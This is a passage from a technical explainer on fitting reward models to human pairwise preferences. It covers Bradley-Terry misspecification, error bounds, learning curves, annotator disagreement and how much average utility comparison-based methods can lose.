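This happens because log-odds change very quickly near 0 and 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.9999 adds 5.3 to the score gap, while going from 0.50 to 0.52 adds only 0.08. The logistic loss barely penalizes small errors near these extremes. Predicting 0.98 when the truth is 0.99 adds only about 0.003 to the excess loss on that pair. Rare labelling errors have a similar effect. If annotators press the wrong button in 1% of comparisons, a true preference of 0.9999 appears as 0.99, which halves the score gap from 9.2 to 4.6.

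Xu and Kankanhalli tested for this sensitivity in a language model by training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. They fixed the preference probability for one pair at 0.99, varied it for a second pair from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and left the third pair out of the training data. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after relatively small changes in the data. The experiment only partly supports the theory, though, because some of the large swings occurred where the formula does not predict them. The model's existing biases or imperfect optimisation may explain those swings.

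They suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, which are less sensitive by their measure, but that measure concerns the probability of a complete ranking. The predicted probability for any two responses still depends on their score gap in the same way, so longer rankings improve pairwise predictions mainly by adding missing comparisons. A developer who needs to know whether people prefer response 1 to response 3 can learn this more reliably by asking annotators to compare those two.

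## How the error changes with the number of comparisons

The excess loss of a reward model includes estimation error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and a misspecification floor, which does not. Once the estimation error is well below the floor, more comparisons of the same kind reduce the loss very little. In simple cases, one can calculate how many comparisons it takes to reach that point.

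### An upper bound

Wills and colleagues prove a bound that keeps the sources of error apart. They state it for DPO, but the argument works with scores and applies equally to a separate reward model. With probability at least 1 − δ, a network fitted to n comparisons satisfies

excess loss ≤ C(LN)^(−4s/d) + (mean squared cycle sum)/24 + 8Rₙ + 2M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The term with C is the error from a reward class that is too small. L and N set the depth and width of the network, d is the number of inputs, and s, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the target scores are. The term falls as the network grows, but slowly if there are many inputs. With s = 1, doubling the width reduces the term by 24% with ten inputs but only 0.3% with a thousand.

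The cycle-sum term depends only on people's preferences and on which responses they compare, so neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. The number 24 is 8 times 3 because the excess loss is at most an eighth of the mean squared error in the log-odds, and even the best scores leave a mean squared error equal to a third of the mean squared cycle sum.

The remaining terms bound the estimation error. Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the networks in the class can fit random coin flips on n examples, and so how easily they overfit. It typically falls as 1/√n for a fixed network, but is usually higher for a larger one. M is the largest possible loss on one comparison, which is log(1 + exp(2B)) if training keeps all scores between −B and B. Wills and colleagues do not work out the best network size for a given n.

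They also derive a lower bound, because an upper bound alone doesn't prove that any error must remain. If every true and every fitted preference probability lies between a and 1 − a, the excess loss is at least a²/6 times the mean squared cycle sum, however large the network is. The condition matters because even a large error in the log-odds adds little to the loss when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. With a = 0.01, the lower bound is 2,500 times smaller than the cycle-sum term in the upper bound. Both bounds exclude unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite.

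### The Condorcet cycle in numbers

In the Condorcet cycle with probabilities of 2/3, the best-fitting scores are equal if annotators see the three pairs equally often. The reward model then predicts 1/2 for every pair and has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931. A predictor that knows the true probabilities has a loss of

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.6365,

so the floor is 0.0566.

For large n, each free score adds about 1/(2n) to the average excess loss. Three responses have two free scores, so the estimation error is about 1/n. It equals the floor near n = 18, although the approximation is rough for so few comparisons.

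| Comparisons | Estimation error | Floor | Total excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 comparisons lowers the total by 14%, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 2%.

When the violation is milder, the estimation error takes more comparisons to fall to the floor. In the ordered example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75, the floor is only 0.0040, and the estimation error reaches it at about 250 comparisons. A reward model also has far more than two free numbers. If it is linear in 4,096 features, a common size for the last layer of a language model with 8 billion parameters, its estimation error is about 2,048/n. Matching a floor of 0.0566 would take about 36,000 comparisons, and matching a floor of 0.0040 would take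 about half a million. Many preference datasets are smaller than that, so if the violation is mild, too little data can still cause more error than the violation does.

The upper bound from Wills and colleagues is close to the exact floor in this example. They assume that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws, so with three equally likely responses, a third of the comparisons pair a response with itself. The reward model makes no error on those comparisons, which reduces the exact floor to two-thirds of 0.0566, or 0.0378. The upper bound is the mean squared cycle sum of three randomly drawn responses, divided by 24. All three responses are different with probability 2/9, in which case the squared cycle sum is (3 log 2)², or 4.32. Otherwise it is zero. The mean is therefore 0.961, and the upper bound is 0.0400. The lower bound, with a = 1/3, is 0.0178. An intermediate step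 in their proof has a(1 − a) instead of a², which would raise the lower bound to 0.0356.

Their estimation terms are much looser. With scores between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 5.8/√n, which falls to 0.0400 only after more than 20,000 comparisons. The actual estimation error falls to the floor of 0.0378 after about 26 comparisons. The bound therefore shows which errors more data can remove, but it is too loose for deciding how much data to buy.

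Wills and colleagues convert excess loss into accuracy with the inequality described earlier, which limits the shortfall in accuracy to the square root of twice the excess loss. At the floor of 0.0566, the shortfall is at most 34 percentage points. The best possible accuracy in the cycle is 66.7%, because a third of annotators disagree with the majority on each pair. Equal scores amount to guessing, which is right 50% of the time, so the actual shortfall is 17 points.

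Scores that rank the responses 1, 2, 3 would be more accurate than equal scores. They agree with the majority on two of the three pairs and are right 55.6% of the time, however small the gaps between the scores. When the choice model is wrong, the scores with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate. A developer may therefore pick a different reward model by loss than by accuracy, even with unlimited data.

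### Uncertainty about the wrong target

Standard software for logistic regression reports error bars that assume the model is correct. If it isn't, the variance of the fitted scores requires the "sandwich" formula, which White's 1982 paper on misspecified models also covers:

variance ≈ A⁻¹ V A⁻¹ / n.

A is the average curvature of the loss at the best-fitting scores, and V is the variance of the loss gradient from one comparison to the next. For a pair with true probability p and fitted probability q, the curvature is q(1 − q), while the average squared gradient is

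p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

If the model is correct, p equals q on every pair, so A equals V and the formula reduces to the usual A⁻¹/n. Otherwise, A and V generally differ. The term p(1 − p) comes from disagreement between annotators. The term (p − q)² arises because the model errs in different directions on different pairs, so the fit depends on which pairs happen to be in the dataset. In the 2/3 cycle, the average squared gradient is 2/9 + 1/36 = 1/4, the same as the curvature, so the estimate of 1/n was correct by coincidence.

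The usual formula can overstate or understate the variance. In the earlier example, people preferred response 1 to 2 with probability 0.55, 1 to 3 with probability 0.55, and 2 to 3 with probability 0.95. When pairs are chosen at random, the formula overstates the variance of the gap between responses 2 and 3 by about 31% and understates the variance of the gap between 2 and 1 by about 5%.

Even correct error bars measure only how far the estimate is likely to be from the best-fitting reward. With 1,000 comparisons in this example, the 95% interval for response 2's score minus response 1's is about 0.25 to 0.63. Most people (55%) prefer response 1, but the interval is entirely above zero, so it seems to show that they prefer response 2. More comparisons would narrow the interval, but it would still exclude the true log-odds of −0.20.

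Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, reduce the variance that comes from the random choice of pairs. They first train an auxiliary model that predicts preferences more flexibly, for example without giving each response a single score. They then fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward to a modified loss:

1. Take the usual loss on the annotated pairs.
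2. Subtract the loss that the auxiliary model's predictions would imply on those pairs.
3. Add the loss that its predictions would imply on new pairs sampled from the reference model.

If the annotated pairs also came from the reference model, the subtraction and the addition cancel on average, so the best-fitting reward stays the same even if the auxiliary model is inaccurate. The new pairs don't need annotators, so a developer can sample as many as computing power allows.

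In the 2/3 cycle, a perfect auxiliary model would remove the 1/36 and leave 2/9. The estimation error falls from 1/n to about 0.89/n, and the floor stays at 0.0566. With 100 comparisons, the total excess loss drops only from 0.0666 to 0.0655. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that their method lowers the variance if the model is wrong and brings no first-order gain if it is right. In their formula for the regret of the trained policy, the part due to misspecification is the same with and without the method. The method is "robust" in that it estimates a wrong model more efficiently, but it doesn't correct the model.

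Their experiments show larger gains than this theory can explain. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4o-mini picked the new method's answers over those of ordinary DPO about 80% of the time. The gain on summaries of Reddit posts was modest. The method also beat DPO on film reviews with simulated Bradley-Terry preferences, where the theory predicts no gain. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO estimated the preferences poorly there. If so, part of the gain on real data may also come from better training rather than better handling of misspecification.

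### Margin and connectivity

A developer may care less about excess loss than about whether the reward model ranks responses correctly. Pukdee and colleagues attribute ranking accuracy to margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the absolute difference between the target scores of its two responses. Connectivity describes how well the collected comparisons link the responses on which the developer will evaluate the model.

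If the error in a fitted score gap is smaller than the margin, the fitted gap has the right sign. Choose any threshold k. The reward model orders a pair correctly whenever the margin is at least k and the error is below k, so

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − P(error ≥ k).

By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error of at least k is no more than the mean squared error divided by k². Therefore

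accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − (mean squared gap error)/k².

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, and the mean squared gap error is 0.05. Then the guaranteed accuracy is 0.90 − 0.05/0.25, or 70%. Cutting the squared error to a quarter of that value raises the guarantee to 85%. This would take four times the data if the squared error falls as 1/n, and 16 times if it falls at the slower 1/√n rate typical of the general bound.

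Training controls the error on the collected pairs, but the accuracy bound depends on the error on the test pairs, and connectivity relates the two. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all choices of two reward functions in the class. The numerator is the mean squared difference between their score gaps on the collected pairs. The denominator is the variance, across test responses to the same prompt, of the difference between their scores. If connectivity is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree about the test responses.

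The mean squared gap error on test pairs is at most the error on the collected pairs multiplied by a factor of 2 divided by the connectivity. For three responses with freely adjustable scores and all pairs equally common, the connectivity is 3 and the factor is 0.67. If annotators never compare responses 1 and 3, the connectivity falls to 1.5 and the factor rises to 1.3. If only 1% of comparisons involve response 3, split evenly between the other two, the connectivity is 0.045 and the factor is 44.

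The main theorems of Pukdee and colleagues assume that the preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the reward class contains the target. A more general theorem in their appendix allows a reward class too small to contain the target, and adds terms that don't shrink with more data. It still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, so none of these theorems apply when that model is wrong.

The argument extends to the best-fitting reward as the target, at least for linear rewards. The bound then guarantees agreement with that reward's order, which may differ from what majorities prefer. In the Condorcet cycle with equally common pairs, all the margins of the best-fitting reward are zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. High connectivity doesn't correct for a wrong choice model either. If annotators never compare responses 1 and 3 in the cycle, connectivity is still half its value under equal sampling,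 but the reward model ranks response 1 above response 3 even though most people prefer response 3.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effects of margins and connectivity on 16 artificial items. To vary the margins, they spaced the target scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. The network then learned the order from far fewer comparisons, though the advantage shrank as the data grew. To vary connectivity, they changed how often the rejected response was a high-scoring one. Connectivity was about 4 when they slightly favoured low-scoring rejected responses, but fell to 0.03 when they drew almost only the worst ones and to 0.006 when they drew almost only the best. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. In a separate test, raising connectivity helped only when margins were already large.

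They also trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real dataset, using fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback. One of the training sets, SHP, consists of preferences based on Reddit votes.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
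| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but was more accurate than both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback had fairly high connectivity and the largest margins, and was the most accurate. But PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and was no less accurate. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margins from other differences, such as subject matter. The connectivity values are also hard to interpret. In theory, training and test pairs from the same distribution have a connectivity of 1, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. Connectivity measures the worst case over thousands of features, so it probably reflects whichever combination of features happens to be rare in the sample.

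The experiment cannot show whether the choice model is wrong, because the test labels come from another reward model. That model gives each response a single score, so the labels contain no cycles.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a related quantity that doesn't require knowing the true reward. They calculate how each score gap in the dataset changes with each parameter of the fitted network, and combine the results in a matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is positive only if the comparisons carry information about every change in the parameters. If it is positive and the network's derivatives are limited, their bound on the parameter error falls to zero as comparisons accumulate, whereas the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues for non-linear rewards levels off above zero.

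The bound reaches zero because Chen and colleagues assume that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the network can represent the true reward. They leave open what happens if the network cannot. If people's preferences formed a cycle, the computed bound could still shrink towards zero while the predicted probabilities stayed wrong. The bound also fails when the network has more parameters than there are comparisons, as nearly all language models do, because the rank of the matrix is at most the number of comparisons and its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero.

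The method may still help choose which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues trained an 84-parameter network on 100 comparisons from a simulated running robot, and it reached 73.4% accuracy. Adding 50 random samples raised accuracy to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. The labels came from a known reward, so this is evidence only about estimation error.

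### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a reward model's error against the number of comparisons. If the curve flattens, the developer may suspect that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but the flattening can have other causes.

The controlled experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, described earlier, measured the error with and without misspecification. They violated the Bradley-Terry model by adding small cyclic preferences among groups of three items, balanced so that every item kept its overall win rate. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical distance from the best-fitting reward was 0.073 with the cycles and 0.098 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the error in the preference probabilities was clearly larger with the cycles.

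The curve for the correct model also flattened. An error that falls as 1/√n would have shrunk by a factor of 32 between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, but this model's error shrank by a factor of only 2.5 and barely moved over the final fourfold increase in data. Something other than the choice model, perhaps the training procedure, must have limited it. Without both curves to compare, one could easily have mistaken this plateau for an error floor caused by misspecification.

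In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the largest learning curves. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where users vote on answers, and measured the logistic loss on test sets from other sources. On adversarial tests, which contain planted errors or fluent but irrelevant answers, the loss fell steadily as a power of the number of pairs. Among tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the larger models showed this pattern on more tests than the smaller ones. On subjective tests, which are based on the preferences of people or AI judges, the loss did not clearly improve.

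Wang and colleagues attribute the flat curves to style. As the data grew, their models became more neutral about style, while some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers. If they are right, the training voters and the test judges have different preferences, and more votes from the same forums won't remove the difference, even if Bradley-Terry describes both groups perfectly. Cyclic training preferences cannot explain the flat curves, because the training labels come from a single vote count for each answer.

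With the number of comparisons fixed, accuracy still depended heavily on their source. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. On RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, its accuracy was 76.7% with Stack Exchange data, 66.1% with Quora data and 59.5% with Reddit data. Although the subjective curves were flat, the extra forum data helped when the models were later fine-tuned on human preferences. It improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks, with the largest gains when human data was scarce.

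A plateau may also be temporary. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model declined slowly over about the first 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences, but one training run is weak evidence for that.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much the true reward of a system's answers improves when the system optimises them against a fitted reward. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, so they followed a single score by design. Smaller models learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The improvement grew roughly as √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons, provided the policy could move far enough from the reference model. Under that formula, going from 1,000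 to 10,000 comparisons raises the improvement by 15%, and going from 100,000 to a million raises it by less than 10%.

The slowdown comes from the search for good answers. With n comparisons, annotators see at most 2n answers. If the rewards of those answers follow a normal distribution, the best is only about √(2 log 2n) standard deviations above the average. This limit applies even to a perfect reward model. Aouad and colleagues found that the formula also fits when the simulated annotator makes random errors, so diminishing returns of this kind are not evidence against Bradley-Terry.

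### Finding the cause of a plateau

Suppose a reward model's loss on fresh comparisons levels off at 0.62. Part of that loss comes from disagreement or noise in the labels, and even a perfect predictor would incur it. A developer can estimate that part by collecting many votes on the same pairs. If each vote goes to the more popular response in its pair with probability 0.73, the lowest possible loss is 0.58, so the excess loss is about 0.04.

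The bound from Wills and colleagues then limits how much of the excess can come from the choice model. If the mean squared cycle sum is 0.36, the floor is at most 0.36/24, or 0.015, so at least 0.025 of the excess must have another cause. To calculate this, the developer needs comparisons that form closed loops among responses drawn from the same source as the training pairs.

A larger network or longer training may lower the remaining error. If neither does, the network may lack information that affects people's choices. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study systems that must infer a hidden state, such as a user's goal, from what they observe. In their bound, more comparisons reduce the sampling error, but a separate term for errors in inferring the hidden state shrinks only if the inference improves. If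 two users type the same prompt but want different things, a model that sees only the prompt will treat their disagreement as noise. Giving the model the earlier conversation as well may reduce the loss that seemed unavoidable.

If the test loss stays flat as comparisons are added, the developer can check whether the test set is the cause by measuring the loss on new pairs from the training source. If only the test loss is flat, the judges or the responses probably differ between the two sources. Even if the loss on the training source is low, the choice model could still be wrong, because those pairs may rarely include the comparisons on which it fails.

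Estimating the cycle sums takes many votes because sampling noise inflates the squared cycle sum. With 25 votes on each pair and probabilities near 0.70, the noise adds about 0.57, more than the 0.36 in this example. The developer has to subtract that amount and average over many triples. With 50 triples, the standard error is still about 0.19, so an estimate of 0.36 would be barely distinguishable from zero.

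## Pooling annotators who disagree

The error that more data cannot remove may come entirely from pooling annotators. Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their pooled preferences can violate it. A reward model trained without annotator identities learns the average of the annotators' preference probabilities. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Averaging probabilities does not preserve this relation because the logistic function is nonlinear.

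Suppose half the annotators give three responses the scores 4, 2 and 0, and the other half choose at random. The first half prefer response 1 to 2 and response 2 to 3 with probability 0.88, and response 1 to 3 with probability 0.98. Averaging these with the other half's 0.50 gives 0.69, 0.69 and 0.74, which are close to the probabilities in the earlier ordered example (0.70, 0.70 and 0.75). The pooled cycle sum is 0.55, although it is zero within each half. A mixture of careful and indifferent annotators could therefore produce that example's violation too, even though nobody disagrees about the order.

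When annotators disagree about the order, their pooled preferences can form a cycle, as with three annotators whose rankings are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The cycle is weaker if each annotator's choices are noisy. If each annotator follows Bradley-Terry with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, each majority shrinks from 0.67 to 0.53, and the misspecification floor falls from 0.057 to about 0.0015.

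### Strength of preference

Pooling can also cause trouble when Bradley-Terry fits the pooled data perfectly. Suppose 60% of people favour response 1 by 2 units and 40% favour response 2 by 8 units. The pooled probability of preferring response 1 is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−8) ≈ 0.53,

so the best-fitting reward puts response 1 ahead by about 0.11. But the average score gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −2, which favours response 2. A single pair cannot form a cycle, so the excess loss falls to zero as comparisons accumulate, and the reward model only becomes more certain that response 1 is better.

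Comparisons carry little information about how large a strong preference is. An annotator whose scores for two responses differ by 3 picks the higher-scoring one 95% of the time, and a difference of 8 raises this only to 99.97%. If the 40% favoured response 2 by 3 units instead of 8, the two responses would have equal average scores, but the pooled probability of choosing response 1 would change only from 0.53 to 0.55.

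*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a more lopsided case. Nine people in ten prefer one response by half a unit, and the tenth finds it offensive and scores it 10.5 units below the alternative. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average score is 0.6 lower. Another example in the paper has two groups of equal size. One group scores response 1 at 6 and response 2 at 1, and the other scores them at 3 and 9. Response 2 has the higher average and narrowly wins the direct comparison. Adding a third response that both groups score at 2 puts response 1 first in the fitted ranking, because response 1 beats the third response more often than response 2 does.

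Calling response 2 better in the 60/40 example assumes that a unit means the same for everyone. But a Bradley-Terry score gap measures the strength of a person's preference relative to the noise in their choices. The 40% would make the same choices whether they cared four times as much as the majority or cared equally and chose more consistently. In the second case, their 8 units equal 2 of the majority's, and the average favours response 1 by 0.4. Averaging also assumes that a large benefit to some people can outweigh a smaller loss to others, which is a moral judgement that no amount of preference data can settle.

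### Finer representations

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a larger network's ability to distinguish more responses is not always an advantage when annotators disagree. They consider a reward model that turns each prompt and response into a representation (a list of numbers) and computes the score from it, so two responses with the same representation must receive the same score.

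Let p be the pooled preference probability for a pair, and q the reward model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the representation cannot tell apart from this one. With D for the Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier, the excess loss is exactly

average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q).

The first term, the embedding loss, is the information the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, is the remaining difference between the averaged preferences and the model's predictions. If no scores can reproduce the averaged preferences, some of that difference will remain however well the developer fits the scores. The split is exact because q is the same for all pairs that share a representation, so only their average preference affects the fit.

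Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with the Condorcet cycle of three responses in which each majority is 2/3. The table adds numbers to their example, assuming that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the three.

| Representation | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all three responses alike | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Treats 1 and 3 alike | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
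| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

When the representation can't distinguish responses 1 and 3, their results against response 2 are averaged. One loses to response 2 and the other beats it, so the average is 1/2 and the cycle disappears. A finer representation separates responses 1 and 3 again, and the loss in agreement rises because the scores now have to fit a cycle.

The total doesn't rise here, and with unlimited data and no other restriction on the scores, a finer representation never raises the lowest achievable excess loss. Any reward that a coarser representation allows is still available, since the scores need not depend on the extra detail. The agreement cost of the best fit can therefore grow by at most the amount that the embedding loss falls.

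Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the loss rises as the representation gets finer, but the loss itself may stay constant or fall as the bound gets closer to it. The bound is the sum of two others, a falling lower bound on the embedding loss and a rising lower bound on the agreement cost. Their theorem also restricts the prediction for each pair to the range between p̃ and its complement. This range changes with the representation, so a finer representation may rule out a reward that a coarser one allowed, and the argument about ignoring extra detail does not cover that case.

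Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation gained dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though they say only that this "may" happen on MT-Bench. They present these results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the effect.

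In the DPO experiments, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed, averaged its implied rewards within each group of indistinguishable responses, and varied only the grouping. A finer grouping exposes more of that policy's errors, so a rising total does not show that a policy trained with a finer representation would be worse. In the reward-model experiments, they used gradient descent to refit one score per group for each grouping. A finer grouping cannot raise the lowest achievable loss there, so any increase must have another cause, such as incomplete optimisation.

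A developer with few comparisons may still do better with a coarse representation, though the advantage shrinks as data accumulate. In the Condorcet cycle, giving every response the same score has the same floor as fitting three separate scores, but it avoids the estimation error of about 1/n calculated earlier.

### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how often majority votes contain a cycle when each annotator has a consistent ranking. They assume that at least three annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. With n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

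1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.

The simplest version assumes that all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators ranking three responses then produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. This probability rises only toward 8.8% as the number of annotators grows without limit, but it rises much further with more responses because there are more triples that could form a cycle. For example, 120 responses can be split into 40 triples that share no responses. With three annotators, each triple has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 90%.

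Pooled preferences can contain a cycle even when the Bradley-Terry model's error is small. If 1,000 annotators each rank the responses at random, most pooled probabilities are within a few percentage points of 1/2. A reward model that gives every response the same score would then have an excess loss of about 0.0005, so the best-fitting reward model's excess loss is no larger, even if cycles are nearly certain.

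The more general version lets some responses be better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed limits as the number of responses grows. An annotator then ranks response 1 above response 2 with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the score, so the population's preferences have no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel. For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and 0, three annotators produce a majority cycle 1.1% of the time, and 101 annotators almost never do.

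The theorem is therefore good evidence that a small panel's majority votes on many responses will contain cycles, but it does not show that a large population's preferences will. For a large population to have cycles, people must differ in more systematic ways, as the three groups with rotated rankings do.

### One judge per pair

Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. If those labels form a ranking, the fitted reward recovers it. The fitted reward also puts a response first if it wins all its comparisons, even when the labels among the others form a cycle.

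When each pair has one label, a response's Borda score is the share of its opponents that it beat. With ten responses and every pair compared once, a response that won all nine of its comparisons must come first in the Borda order, because every other response lost at least one.

These guarantees apply to the labels, which may differ from what most people prefer. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95, a majority prefers response 1 to each of the others. But if one random person judges each pair, response 1 wins both its comparisons only 30% of the time, while response 2 wins both of its comparisons 43% of the time. The labels form a cycle 25% of the time. A network that learns from many similar prompts will average over these labels and so recover the pooled probabilities and the Borda order.

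Xiao and colleagues propose that developers who can afford several judges per pair replace the separate labels with a single majority label, then train the reward model as usual. In the five-voter colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, this would put blue first instead of red. Two judges per pair already double the cost of annotation. Getting the majority right with 95% confidence takes about 15 judges if 70% of people agree, but about 270 if only 55% do. Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, so they don't help when a minority has the stronger preferences.

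### The cost in average utility

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose by relying on comparisons. Each person in the model has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers response 1 to 2 with probability σ(b(u₁ − u₂)). The number b, which is the same for everyone, controls how reliably people choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data.

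If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b)).

If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, a method that picks the response with the highest fitted reward has distortion at most the square of this number.

| b | Probability of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the fitted reward |
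|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large b, the worst case for the fitted reward is at least about b, or twice the unavoidable amount.

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let b be 5, and suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Response A then beats each of the others with probability 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, which is almost exactly 1/2, and the others tie among themselves. Bradley-Terry fits these preferences with equal scores, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and every other response has 0.08. A method that uses only separate comparisons cannot identify A, however many people provide them. Picking at random among many responses gives a distortion of about 2.5.

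Gölz and colleagues also bound the error from finite data, which adds to the distortion and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. When each person makes one comparison and the rarest response appears half as often, the same guarantee requires about four times as many people. If training limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with b. It can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. Nash learning, which does not fit a reward, still achieves the lowest possible distortion.

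These ratios depend on what counts as zero utility. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would change no choices, but the average utilities in the example would become 1.20 and 1.08, a ratio of only 1.11. Assuming that everyone has the same b also determines how utilities compare across people, since a more consistent chooser then counts as someone who cares more. The example with equal win rates is more persuasive than any particular ratio, because it shows that the comparisons can lack the necessary information altogether.

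### What comparisons leave hidden

If annotators fall into distinct types, a developer might hope to find the types and model each one separately. Anonymous comparisons of two responses are not enough for this. Consider one population in which everyone is indifferent among three responses, and another in which half the people have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and the other half have −2, 0 and 2. In both populations, every pair splits evenly. Other questions do tell them apart:

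| Question | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better, 1 or 3? | 50% choose 1 | 50% choose 1 |
| Which of the three is best? | 33% choose 2 | 12% choose 2 |
| Ask the same person about 1 and 3 twice | 50% give the same answer twice | 96% give the same answer twice |

In the divided population, everyone ranks Response 2 in the middle, so people rarely put it first. A full ranking of the three responses would contain this information and more.

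Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report the general result in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of hidden types, and that identification requires rankings of at least three responses. Rankings of three are not always enough. Three responses have six possible rankings, whose probabilities contain five free numbers. A model with three types of annotator has eight free numbers to estimate, with two scores for each type and two for the types' shares of the population.

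*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly argues that when annotators with no preference must choose anyway, their choices can look like a real division of opinion. A better estimator can't tell the two apart from anonymous labels. A developer could offer a "neither" option or ask the same person again. But people may repeat an answer because they remember it or misread the question the same way both times, so a stable disagreement need not reflect different values.

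### Remedies and their data costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that the fitted reward follows the Borda order, also propose a remedy that works with the existing comparisons. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data.

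The method was tested on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The combined training data did not record which instructions each annotator had followed, so those instructions were the hidden context. The method detected this hidden context, and using the low end of each response's score distribution made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training).

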